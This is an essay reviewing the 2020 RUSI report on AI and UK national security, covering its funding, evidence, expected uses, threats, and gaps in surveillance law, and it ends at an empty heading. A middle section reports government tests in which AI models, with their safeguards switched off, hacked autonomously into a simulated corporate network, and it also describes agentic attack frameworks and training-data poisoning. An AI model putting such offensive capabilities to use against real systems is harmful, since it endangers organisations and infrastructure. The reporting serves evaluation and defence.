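# RUSI's 2020 report on artificial intelligence and UK national security, commissioned by GCHQ

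## How the report was commissioned and researched, 2019–2020

*Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, by Alexander Babuta, Marion Oswald and Ardi Janjeva, is a research paper on how Britain's intelligence agencies might use AI and what rules they would need to do so. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, published it in April 2020. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, commissioned and paid for it. The authors concluded that AI could help the agencies work through far more data than their analysts can handle, but that none of the uses they identified could replace human judgement. They also called for new guidance alongside the existing law, because new ways of analysing data can raise further questions about privacy and human rights.

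Babuta was a research fellow at RUSI and Janjeva was a research analyst there. Oswald was a legal academic at Northumbria University and an associate fellow of RUSI, and chaired the data ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police. Two months earlier, Babuta and Oswald had published a RUSI paper on algorithms in policing. The three authors drew on that background when they suggested Algocare, a policing framework that Oswald helped to write, as a starting point for the agencies.

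### The agencies and the law they work under

The UK has three intelligence agencies. GCHQ intercepts communications and, through its National Cyber Security Centre, helps defend British networks. MI5, the Security Service, deals with threats inside the country, such as terrorism and espionage. MI6, the Secret Intelligence Service, gathers intelligence abroad. Statutes from 1989 and 1994 define the agencies' functions and allow them to obtain or disclose information only as far as those functions require.

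The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (IPA) governs most of the UK intelligence agencies' digital work. It covers interception, hacking (which the Act calls "equipment interference"), large datasets about individuals, and communications data, meaning the who, when and where of a message but not its content. To use the most intrusive powers, an agency needs a warrant from a minister, which a senior judge must then approve. The judges belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which calls this two-stage approval the "double lock" in *What we do*. IPCO's inspectors also check afterwards how the agencies have used their powers.

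All of this is subject to two legal requirements, necessity and proportionality. The agency must need the intrusion for a lawful aim, such as protecting national security, and the intrusion must not be excessive for what it achieves. Reading one suspect's messages to stop a bombing would probably be lawful on these grounds, but collecting a whole town's messages to catch a shoplifter would not. Section 2 of the Act also requires the agency to consider whether a less intrusive method would work. The requirements apply even to individual searches. Babuta and colleagues, drawing on IPCO's inspection findings, report that GCHQ analysts must write down why a query of bulk data is necessary and proportionate before they run it.

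Most of the argument is over the word "bulk". Bulk collection means gathering data about many people, most of them of no intelligence interest, and filtering and searching it later. A warrant under Part 6 of the Act, *Bulk warrants*, can authorise GCHQ to do this with the communications of people outside the British Islands. It will sometimes also collect communications from people in the UK. According to the UK government's *Factsheet Bulk Interception*, analysts need a separate examination warrant to read or listen to the content of communications solely between people in the UK.

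The fullest public description of how bulk interception works comes from David Anderson (2016), in *Investigatory Powers Bill: bulk powers review*. Anderson was then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, and Babuta and colleagues rely on the review's account of three stages:

1. **Collection.** GCHQ chooses which "bearers" to tap. A bearer is one of the communication links that make up the global internet, and a single undersea cable can carry dozens of them. GCHQ picks those whose traffic seems most likely to have intelligence value, a small proportion of the total.
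2. **Filtering.** GCHQ's systems sort the traffic on those bearers and automatically throw away what is least likely to be useful.
3. **Selection for examination.** GCHQ runs queries on what remains. A simple query looks for one target, for example by a phone number or an email address. A complex query combines several criteria, which cuts down the false matches.

The third stage usually still leaves too much to read, so analysts use their experience to guess which results are worth opening. They never look at most of what GCHQ has collected. Even so, Anderson recorded that just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reporting, and more than half of its reporting on terrorism, drew on bulk interception. MI5 and MI6 did not intercept in bulk themselves, but both used the results.

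### Why GCHQ wanted the study

GCHQ's first reason for commissioning the report was the volume of data. On 21 January 2019 Paul Killworth, GCHQ's deputy director for strategic policy, spoke on the record at RUSI. Babuta wrote up the event in RUSI's *A New Generation of Intelligence*, which argued that the agencies' data had grown "far beyond the capacity of human analysts alone". Killworth said that "either we adapt to start using new techniques, or we become irrelevant".

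That October Killworth and Jo Cavan, GCHQ's director of strategy, policy and engagement, set out the case at more length in *GCHQ embraces AI, but not as a black box* (2019). It was part of a debate titled *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?* on the website about:intel. Their examples were fairly modest and included sorting seized media for images of child sexual abuse, spotting odd activity on a network and running the cooling in a data centre. They conceded that information overload was an old complaint, made about the telegraph in the nineteenth century. They saw the speed at which technology and its risks were changing as the harder problem.

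GCHQ's other reason was political. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about American and British surveillance, and the British government spent the following years explaining powers it had kept secret. According to Babuta and colleagues, the government publicly acknowledged the bulk powers and equipment interference in 2015. It kept one of the bulk powers, the acquisition of communications data from phone and internet companies, secret until it published the draft of the new law that November. Anderson knew about this power while writing an earlier review of surveillance law that year, but could not mention it.

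When Killworth spoke at RUSI, little more than three years had passed since the government publicly admitted to bulk acquisition. Killworth told the audience that GCHQ had learned from the Snowden affair to talk to civil society, academics and technologists about new methods. Killworth was open about the partly self-interested reason: "If we don't have trust, ultimately we won't have the laws and powers". A study by an outside institute that consulted civil society, among others, fits that strategy well.

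Exactly what GCHQ commissioned is a little unclear. A footnote in the about:intel article describes a "second phase" of a RUSI project, which GCHQ was sponsoring in collaboration with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, to develop "principles and guidelines". When RUSI announced the commission, it promised a final report in spring 2020 with recommendations for government policy. Babuta and colleagues mention no phases and do not name the Centre as a partner. They often say what future guidance should do, but their paper has no list of recommendations and does not set out the guidelines themselves.

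### How the authors gathered their evidence

Babuta and colleagues drew mainly on confidential interviews and focus groups. They consulted people from the agencies, other government departments, the police, the armed forces and private companies, along with academics, lawyers and civil society representatives. They also did what they call a targeted literature review, covering academic research, think-tank reports and government documents. Some of their material was "closed-source", meaning the public cannot consult it.

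*Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* does not give the number of people interviewed or break the participants down by type, and RUSI's web page for the paper gives no figure either. These omissions matter because the paper describes the participants in two ways. The introduction has the long list above, but according to the note on sources, the content comes primarily from interviews and focus groups with people "from across the UK national security community", which sounds much narrower. A study with two campaigners among sixty officials would be very different from one with twenty, and readers cannot tell which of these, if either, RUSI carried out.

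Four people from outside RUSI and the project's steering committee commented on a draft. One was Eric Kind, a surveillance expert who had given evidence to Parliament on the 2016 Act and had earlier written a detailed critique of bulk interception for a legal challenge by the campaign group Privacy International.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

GCHQ, the agency under study, paid for the work. The authors acknowledge that they "omitted or sanitised" some content in consultation with unnamed "project partners", and warn that they cannot always give a source for a finding. All three practices are normal for research on secret organisations and probably unavoidable, but together they mean that an outsider cannot repeat the study or check much of it.

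The authors say that the findings are their own and that the edits "in no way influence the overall findings or conclusions". RUSI says that it kept full editorial independence and that funders have no influence on its findings. There is no particular reason to doubt these statements, but readers cannot check them because they cannot see what the edits removed.

RUSI says on its *Funding* page that it receives no core funding from government. It carried out 140 research projects in the year to March 2020. The Charity Commission's entry for *The Royal United Services Institute for Defence and Security Studies* shows a total income of £13 million for that year, of which about £575,000, under 5%, came from government contracts. None of these figures isolates what GCHQ paid, but RUSI clearly did not depend on it. The institute did have some interest in maintaining the relationship, because GCHQ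 also supported a series of workshops on government AI strategy. Babuta and Janjeva worked on these too, and RUSI describes them in *UK Government's Future UK AI Strategy*.

The authors included points that GCHQ, their funder, might have preferred to leave out. They doubted that software could usefully predict what an individual will do, although official reviews of counterterrorism were then calling for more behavioural analytics. They cited European case law against the assumption that automated analysis of someone's data is less intrusive than a person reading it. They also reported that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office had reprimanded MI5 in 2019 for handling personal data unlawfully.

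Much of the paper matches what GCHQ already thought. Six months before it came out, Cavan and Killworth had written that AI should augment human judgement, that it does badly where context matters or where the past is a poor guide to the future, and that GCHQ expected to restrict "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can explain. Babuta and colleagues reach much the same positions. They also frame the agencies' need for AI as an "obligation to innovate", a phrase from Babuta's article of February 2019, before the research was complete. This overlap doesn't make the conclusions wrong, but those that rest on confidential interviews with agency staff can't count as an independent second opinion on the agencies' views. The doubts about prediction are better supported, because Babuta and colleagues cite published research on violence, terrorism and forecasting that anyone can check.

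Some of the technical material is weaker. To support the claim that AI can "uniquely" detect previously unseen cyber threats, Babuta and colleagues quote a report by Darktrace, a company that sells AI for that purpose, and offer no independent test. They also quote Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to intelligence agencies, at length in favour of "augmented intelligence", meaning software that gathers and flags information for a human analyst. Palantir's commercial interest matters less here because the academic research also supports keeping an analyst in charge, but Babuta and colleagues could have noted that Palantir was describing the kind of product it sells.

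### How the press presented it

Newspapers and broadcasters mostly led with the threat. *UK spies will need artificial intelligence*, from BBC News, opened with the hostile states and criminals whose AI the agencies would have to counter. In the Financial Times article *UK intelligence urged to step up AI use to counter cyber threats* (2020), Babuta similarly warned that without the right infrastructure the UK might fail to keep pace with its adversaries. The BBC also reported the doubts about prediction and the call for new safeguards, but quoted Babuta on the opposite danger of "stifling innovation" by dwelling on dystopian scenarios. For *British spies urged to use artificial intelligence to fight security threats*, City A.M. sought outside comment from a director of Darktrace, who called AI "a win for privacy and for security".

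Some of the coverage implied that the researchers had more access to secret material than they claimed. The BBC wrote of "unprecedented access to British intelligence", and City A.M. of "access to top-secret British intelligence". Babuta and colleagues say that they held confidential conversations and used some closed sources, but nowhere say that they saw top-secret material. ITPro's headline, *UK spies need AI to counter cyber threats, says GCHQ report*, attributed the paper to GCHQ, which had paid for it, though the article named RUSI and all three authors.

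## The uses and threats the report expected, and how they turned out

Babuta and colleagues gave more space to how the agencies themselves could use AI than to the threats, which newspapers led with. They sorted the possible uses into office work, network defence and intelligence analysis.

### Office work, network defence and analysis

Babuta and colleagues expected the most immediate gains in routine work. Software could take over much of the agencies' work of booking rooms, sorting job applications and running background checks. It could also help to check that staff follow the law. In 2019, Kilian Vieth and Thorsten Wetzling, of the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, had proposed a "hidden pattern detector" for this. An oversight body would run it over an agency's database logs to look for improper use, such as an analyst repeatedly looking up people unconnected to any case.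 Babuta and colleagues thought that automating some checks would also give oversight staff more time for difficult technical questions.

Traditional antivirus software compares files with a list of known threats, so it misses new ones. An AI system defending a network could instead learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. If a payroll computer that usually talks only to the office printer began sending large files abroad at night, the system would raise an alarm or cut the connection. Similar methods might expose staff who were stealing data. They could also confirm that the person at a keyboard is still the one who logged in, by analysing how that person moves the mouse or constructs sentences.

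The government has since funded AI for cyber defence, partly to find weaknesses before attackers do, a use Babuta and colleagues did not discuss. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, described Project DROMOS, in which officials used advanced AI models to search government systems for weaknesses. They planned a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues". Cyber Shield, a planned network of AI agents, is too new to judge but is closer to their idea, since its first phase, with £60 million allocated, will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks.

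The third use, intelligence analysis, covered several tasks. Software could transcribe and translate intercepted calls, or identify speakers so that analysts can search hours of recordings by voice. It could also summarise video. The Software Engineering Institute in the United States was developing a system to alert military operators when, for example, someone in drone footage plants a bomb by a road. With bulk data, AI could find connections across several datasets and improve the choice of what an analyst opens. (Whether this makes bulk collection less intrusive is a separate dispute.)

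The most contentious task was behavioural analytics, which applies algorithms to data about individuals to draw inferences about them or predict what they will do. An agency could use it to find disloyal staff, potential informants, or terrorists who have not yet acted.

### The argument over predicting individuals

After the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, MI5 and counterterrorism police proposed a "step change" in their use of data, partly to notice worrying activity by people they had stopped investigating. In an official review of their progress in June 2019, David Anderson wrote that "behavioural analytics is here to stay". He thought it could improve the assessment of existing suspects and find people whom nobody had reported. Some indicators were specific, such as trying to obtain a firearm, but Anderson also saw a use for much vaguer ones, such as personal frustrations, with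 people already under suspicion.

Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared statistical forecasts with the unstructured judgement of professionals in many fields, and the statistical forecasts have typically been more accurate. Babuta and colleagues accept this, but object that forecasts that are accurate on average across a group can mislead about any one member. In studies of violent offenders, methods that left some room for professional judgement also did better than statistics alone.

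Terrorism is harder to predict than ordinary violence because there are so few past attacks to learn from. The attackers also differ too widely in background, behaviour and motive to fit a consistent profile. The psychologist John Monahan concluded in 2011 that research had "largely failed to find" valid, nontrivial risk factors for terrorism. He argued that assessing the risk an individual poses is impossible without such factors.

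Babuta and colleagues also cite a large, general test of prediction, *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik and colleagues. The organisers gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and eviction, and the organisers scored the predictions using families whose outcomes they had withheld. A score of 0 meant a model did no better than guessing the average, and 1 meant perfect prediction. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

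This is decent evidence that individual lives can remain mostly unpredictable even with a lot of data and modern methods. It doesn't settle the question for the agencies, because their data might include a suspect's messages and purchases, which could be more useful for predicting a planned attack than a family survey is for predicting a child's grades. But attacks may also be harder to predict, because the people planning them try to hide it and terrorism is far rarer than eviction.

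Because attackers are rare, even a very accurate test would flag mostly people who are not attackers, a further problem that Babuta and colleagues do not work through. To illustrate with figures that are not from their paper, suppose that 500 people in a population of 50 million are planning attacks, and that a test flags 99% of them and clears 99% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 495 attackers, but it would also flag about 500,000 other people. Only about one flagged person in 1,000 would be an attacker. No known test for future terrorists comes anywhere near 99% accuracy.

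The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on whom the agencies test. If they applied the same test to 3,000 people already under investigation, of whom 30 were planning attacks, it would flag about 30 attackers and about 30 others, so about half of the alarms would be correct. Anderson's case is therefore much stronger for ranking existing suspects than for finding unknown ones.

### Why the authors settled on augmented intelligence

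Babuta and colleagues concluded that predicting individual behaviour was "neither feasible nor desirable". They recommended augmented intelligence, in which software flags records and an analyst decides what they mean. GCHQ later adopted this approach. It keeps some of the benefit of automation, since collecting and sorting records takes a lot of time, but a person still judges someone's intentions and can consider facts that are not in any dataset. Cressida Dick, then head of the Metropolitan Police, had used the same term in a lecture at RUSI in February 2020, and suggested that the public would more readily accept technology that supports human intelligence than technology that replaces it.

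Flagging is closer to predicting than this suggests, because software that picks out "significant" items relies on a prediction about what matters. If that prediction is based on past attacks, the software has the same shortage of cases to learn from. Babuta and colleagues recognised part of this problem and warned that such a system might screen out relevant context because it was not statistically significant in old data. They cite no trial in which analysts did better with such software than without it, so their claim that it would probably make analysis more efficient is plausible but untested.

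Interest in prediction has continued, including at RUSI. Its later briefing, *AI Technologies and National Security*, lists "predictive analysis" among the technologies that could help protect the public, although that term covers much more than forecasts about individuals.

### The threats they expected

Babuta and colleagues divided hostile uses of AI into threats to digital, political and physical security. They used the same three headings as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, and cited it for several of their examples. So this part of the paper relies more on published forecasts than on anything the agencies disclosed.

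| Threat | Main examples | How they rated it in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Malware that keeps changing its form; automated scams built from a victim's online traces; poisoned training data | Likely to grow in the coming years |
| Political | Deepfakes, meaning convincing fake video, images or audio made with AI | A significant concern for elections |
| Physical | Drones and self-driving vehicles turned into weapons; attacks on connected devices and infrastructure | Less immediate, with few real cases |

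Poisoning training data means slipping bad examples into the material an AI system learns from. For example, an attacker might teach an antivirus program that a certain piece of malware is harmless.

The report also said that the most capable hostile states probably already had such tools or were developing them, and that other attackers, including criminal groups, would be able to use the same advances "in time".

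### Cyber attacks became cheaper before they became cleverer

For some years the official evidence consisted mostly of forecasts. In January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. By November 2026 it could describe actual attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs in which AI agents carry out a break-in. Their developers originally meant them for security teams testing their own defences.

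The NCSC found that attackers with these frameworks worked faster, searched more thoroughly and learned instantly from failure, at low cost. It also stressed that none of the weaknesses was new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Babuta and colleagues described malware that would adapt to its target and make a series of decisions by itself, which is fairly close to how these frameworks operate. They also feared malware that antivirus software could hardly detect, but the frameworks of 2026 were noisy and easy to spot. The NCSC warned that later ones might not be. The bigger change was that skilled labour became cheap. Babuta and colleagues did predict this, but in their passage on physical threats, where they wrote that AI would probably let low-skilled people carry out attacks that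 once needed expertise.

Laboratory results published a week later gave a more alarming picture. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Its earlier test networks contained a weak path for the models to find. Zero Energy had no such path, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), yet two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK’s hardest AI hacking test* (2026) gave the details:

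| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, none of which AISI had seen before in these tests. The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into.

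The two findings are compatible because the NCSC was describing attackers who mostly used cheap open models or illicitly resold access, while AISI tested the strongest models available with their restrictions removed. "Not novel" was a fair description of attacks in the autumn of 2026, but it would be risky to assume it will stay true once comparable models are cheap and unrestricted. On the day AISI published its results, Haigh (2026) argued in the NCSC article *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

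The public evidence does not clearly show states using AI first and criminals later, as the report expected. The NCSC named a framework called Artex as the one then attracting most attention, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Martin reported that the NCSC's annual review, also from November, forecast that China and Russia would "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by 2028. States may well have had better tools earlier and kept them secret. But once anyone could buy capable models or download them for free, criminals did not have to wait for methods to spread from governments.

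None of this settles what happened to the fear about poisoned training data, since the NCSC's and AISI's findings are about break-ins.

### Deepfakes are common, but their effect on elections is unproven

The best-known studies of AI in recent elections come from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which Babuta went on to direct. Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation* says CETaS researchers found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK's 2024 general election and 11 in the European Union and French elections that year. They found no evidence that AI had affected any of the results. DIGIT reported that CETaS found bot farms posing as American voters and AI-made material attacking candidates in the US election, but again no evidence of a measurable effect on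 the outcome. The researchers worried more about a gradual loss of trust.

These findings should calm some of the fears of 2020, though they don't show that deepfakes have no effect. Counting viral cases shows how many fakes spread widely but gives little evidence of how many voters changed their minds. To measure persuasion, researchers would need to compare people who saw a fake with similar people who did not. An effect of a fraction of a percent could decide a close race and still go undetected.

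Evidence since 2024 is patchier. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* notes that no comprehensive data exist for the 2025 elections, partly because the press lost interest. During Ireland's presidential election that year, a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing and announcing that the vote was cancelled, which was close to what Babuta and colleagues had feared. Connolly won anyway. Ball (2026) reported in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that Vijay Rangarajan, head of the UK's Electoral Commission, cited the video in October 2026 and predicted that something similar in Britain would "move a significant amount of votes". The Irish result isn't evidence for or against that prediction, because nobody knows how Connolly would have done without the video.

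Fakes have become more common. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported in *What's the harm?* (2026) that nearly a quarter of the material it examined was AI-generated. Written fakes have also improved. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, described an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 false stories under their names. Some legitimate outlets published them. Babuta and colleagues concentrated on faked video, but they gave one example of how little technology a deception may need. In 2016, a Pakistani minister responded to a fake news article with a nuclear threat against Israel.

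Babuta and colleagues' most dated remark about deepfakes is that forensic experts could "readily" identify altered media. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, reported that ministers rejected the ban in December 2026 and that the government's view was that there is no failsafe way to tell when AI has made something. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, also found that most chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own, though forensic experts may still do better. Babuta and colleagues' warning that a correction during an election might come too late holds up well. The Electoral Commission is now developing a system to warn candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of their appearing on social media.

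### Physical attacks remain mostly a forecast

Official warnings about physical harm now centre on hacking. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) is that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. According to Martin's account of the annual review, the underlying judgement is that criminals or others are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on such infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks an organisation's computers until it pays, so an attack on a power company or food distributor could cut power to homes or leave shop shelves empty. States are already behind most cyber attacks on UK infrastructure, according to an estimate by the head of the NCSC reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

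Babuta and colleagues included infrastructure, "smart cities" and internet-connected household devices among their physical threats. They ranked physical threats below the others, which looks reasonable so far for infrastructure, since six years later the NCSC still described the AI-powered attack it expected as a future event. That doesn't show whether they were right about their more vivid examples, terrorists with self-guiding drones or hijacked cars. The risk from hijacked cars was always distant, since they quoted a forecast that connected autonomous vehicles would make up 31% of vehicle sales in the UK and wider Europe by 2035.

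### General AI "many decades away"

Babuta and colleagues cited GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced in February 2019, to show how fast language software was improving. The model could write coherent paragraphs and do basic translation, summarising and question answering. Seven years later, Iranian operatives were using a successor to write articles that passed as professional journalism, and OpenAI's latest model was breaking into a well-defended test network for less than the price of a train ticket across Europe.

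The paper's forecast about general AI has held up worst. Babuta and colleagues defined this as machine intelligence with the agency, reasoning and adaptability of a human brain, and wrote that it was "widely accepted" to be "many decades away", if anyone could build it at all. They gave no source. In October 2026 the *Free Press Journal* reported that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years. He defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is a similar standard. He runs a company that is trying to build one and may be wrong about the date, but "many decades" is no longer the accepted view.

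The report found that none of the uses it identified could replace human judgement. That finding was about the narrow systems of 2020, and better models could overturn it for tasks such as translating or summarising. The report's objection to using AI to predict who will become a terrorist is less likely to be overturned. A more capable model would still have few past attacks to learn from, and unless it was extraordinarily accurate, most of the people it flagged in a search of the whole population would be innocent.

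## The gaps the report found in law and oversight

The Investigatory Powers Act makes the agencies justify intrusion mainly when they obtain data. Babuta and colleagues thought AI would expose a weakness in this approach, because it can extract far more from records that an agency already holds. An analyst who looks up one number in a list of phone calls learns who rang it. Software that analyses the whole list could work out who someone's partner is, when they sleep and whether they have started phoning a cancer clinic.

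### Intrusion that grows after collection

IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, a small group of experts that advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, had made the same point in 2018. The panel wrote that the intrusion from obtaining and keeping data "is not a fixed impact", because it depends on whose data it is and what other data an agency can combine with it. The panel said constant reassessment was essential as methods of analysis change. In 2016, Eric Kind, who later commented on a draft of the RUSI paper, had suggested to MPs that separate safeguards might be needed for an "intermediary stage", when computers are processing the data but no analyst has looked at it.

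The existing rules cover some of what happens after collection. GCHQ analysts already had to justify each query of bulk data in writing, and IPCO concluded in its report for 2018 that these justifications met the required standard. A bulk warrant must also list the "operational purposes" for which analysts may examine the material, but these purposes are very broad. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the agencies rely on the full list in the vast majority of their bulk warrants, and nobody has ever applied to modify a purpose. IPCO has been discussing with the government whether the list could be more specific. The current list seems unlikely to stop an agency from trying a new kind of analysis on old data.

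### The proportionality test, before and after a new model

UK courts use four questions to decide whether an interference with a fundamental right is proportionate. The Supreme Court set them out in 2013 in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*. Babuta and colleagues suggest that the agencies could use these questions to assess new technology.

In a hypothetical case, GCHQ lawfully obtains the call records of two million people to trace the contacts of a foreign spy ring, and its analysts look up about 400 numbers. Three years later, GCHQ wants to run a new model over the whole dataset to find couriers for a terrorist group. The model would infer where each of the two million people lives, works and worships, then flag 600 whose routines resemble those of past couriers.

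1. *Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?* Yes, on both occasions. Catching spies and stopping terrorists are both serious aims.
2. *Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?* Three years ago this was easy to show, because call records reveal whom a known spy has phoned. Now it depends on whether the model can find couriers. If GCHQ trained it on a dozen past cases and has not tested it on others, the connection is weak.
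3. *Could a less intrusive measure do the job without unacceptably compromising the aim?* GCHQ could run the model only on people who have been in contact with a known suspect. If that found nearly as many couriers, GCHQ would struggle to justify profiling everyone else.
4. *Is there a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests, given how severe the consequences are?* GCHQ would now be drawing sensitive conclusions about two million people, nearly all of them innocent. Much also depends on what happens to the 600. A quick check by an analyst is a much smaller burden than months of surveillance.

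The data hasn't changed in three years, but GCHQ has to answer three of the four questions again. Its rule about justifying queries would help only if it counted running the model as a query and required analysts to weigh the effect on everyone in the dataset. If analysts wrote a justification only when they opened one of the 600 flagged records, nobody would have justified profiling the other people in the dataset.

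### Whether software can intrude on privacy

The importance of the fair-balance question here depends on a long-running dispute about machine intrusion, which is any intrusion caused by automated processing, whether or not a person sees the data. One side argues that AI can protect privacy because analysts read fewer innocent people's messages if software discards the irrelevant material, and because better targeting reduces collateral intrusion into other people's lives. The other side replies that the intrusion comes from collecting, storing and processing the data, so it makes no difference whether a person or a computer does it.

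European human rights law mostly supports the view that automated processing intrudes on privacy. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled in *S and Marper v UK* (2008) that merely keeping the DNA profiles and fingerprints of people without convictions interfered with their private lives. In a 2015 review of surveillance law, David Anderson noted that the European court had been more willing than English courts to find that the right to privacy applies when the state collects, stores and filters material, "even without human intervention".

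Ronja Kniep, a researcher who studies intelligence agencies, took this further in 2019, arguing that if automatic collection and storage already violate privacy, algorithmic analysis that goes beyond a simple keyword search must do so even more. The premise is a little too strong, because the court treats storage as an interference with privacy, which becomes a violation only if the state can't justify it. But the comparison with keyword search is good. A search for a phone number returns the records that contain it and reveals little about anyone else, while a model that maps relationships or infers beliefs creates new information about everyone whose data it processes.

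In a 2019 High Court case about the Investigatory Powers Act, the government and the civil liberties group Liberty agreed that obtaining and keeping data interferes with privacy, but disagreed about how much. The government said there was no "meaningful" intrusion until someone selected the data for examination. Liberty called this "dangerous and artificial" and said it contradicted decades of Strasbourg rulings. On the government's view, GCHQ would need to justify what it did to the 600 people it flagged in the example above, but would barely need to justify what it did to the other two million.

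Babuta and colleagues warned against assuming that automated processing is less intrusive, but accepted that it could be more proportionate if it made better use of the data. I think how intrusive or proportionate it is depends on what the software replaces.

A program probably reduces intrusion if it sorts 10,000 messages that an analyst would otherwise have read, but adds to it if it processes ten million that nobody would have opened. GCHQ wanted AI largely because it had more data than its analysts could handle, so much of its use is likely to add intrusion. Oswald later took a firmer line than the 2020 paper. According to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*, Oswald said that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if the analysis is automated and no one sees the data.

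### Linked systems and trained models

Several modest intrusions can add up to a serious one. One system might transcribe phone calls, another identify the speakers, and a third map who knows whom. Each might pass a proportionality assessment, but together they could give an agency a searchable record of a person's social life. Babuta and colleagues called this "cumulative intrusion risk" and wanted the agencies to monitor the combined effect. Errors could also accumulate. If the second system confused two voices, the third would place the wrong person among a suspect's contacts.

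An agency may keep a trained model after deleting the data used to train it, but some attacks on the model can still reveal information about that data. A "model inversion" attack estimates what was in the training data, while a "membership inference" attack reveals only whether a particular person's data was there. The legal scholars and computer scientists Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued in 2018 that a model vulnerable to such attacks is itself a set of personal data. Mark Leiser and Francien Dechesne disagreed, arguing that a model contains only numerical correlations and that any re-identification is the work of a skilled human.

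Babuta and colleagues doubted how far the risk of someone recovering training data from a model concerned the agencies, whose models would run on secure systems that outsiders could not easily attack. This addresses theft by outsiders, but leaves open whether an agency that must delete a dataset may keep a model from which its own staff could recover some of the data.

### Bias, opaque models and deference

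A model trained on past cases can learn past prejudices. Critics of predictive policing had found that postcodes could stand in for race, so leaving race out of the data did not remove the bias. Babuta and colleagues also presented the argument in defence of such models, that people are biased too and that testing a model can expose prejudice nobody had measured before. They replied that the law has developed safeguards against human bias over many years but had no equivalent for algorithms.

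Users of deep learning systems generally can't tell which factors produced a result. That may not matter for some tasks, but Babuta and colleagues thought it could be unacceptable when a system draws conclusions about an individual. They also worried that analysts would defer to the software, making decisions automated in practice even when a person had signed them off. They wanted systems to show margins of error in terms that non-specialists could understand. This should help an analyst decide how far to trust a result, but it wouldn't explain why the system had flagged a particular person.

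### Guidance and expertise instead of a new law

Babuta and colleagues wanted new guidance on using AI in national security and better technical expertise for the overseers. The guidance would set out standard ways to test a system in the conditions where an agency would use it, and to keep reassessing its risks. IPCO would bring in outside experts for confidential discussions. Babuta and colleagues wanted these changes to fit within the existing regime, without a new regulator, because they feared that "excessive layers of oversight" would stifle innovation.

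General guidance already existed, and the report's annex lists 19 documents as examples, from bodies including the OECD, Google and the UK Treasury. Most deal with broad principles such as fairness and accountability. One is a Treasury manual on good analysis that is not specific to AI, and another is a US defence strategy that encourages risk-taking. The document closest to the agencies, from the National Cyber Security Centre, helps organisations choose security software. None of them covers whether a GCHQ analyst should run a new model on three-year-old call records.

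IPCO's reprimand of MI5 in 2019 points to a limit of this remedy. MI5 had broken existing rules, so a lack of guidance was not the main problem. IPCO later praised how quickly MI5 responded, which is some evidence that inspection works once inspectors know what is wrong. A more recent case is less encouraging, because it concerns storage devices, which are much easier to track than every inference a model has made. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reported that GCHQ had lost track of thousands of USB sticks, discs and other devices, some of which may hold data obtained under the Act. IPCO said that the underlying issues had come up several years earlier.

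The proposals are also hard to enforce. Babuta and colleagues repeatedly say that "processes are needed", but they seldom say who should act or by when. An agency could reasonably claim to have followed the paper by writing an internal policy and never showing it to anyone outside.

### What European courts have decided since 2020

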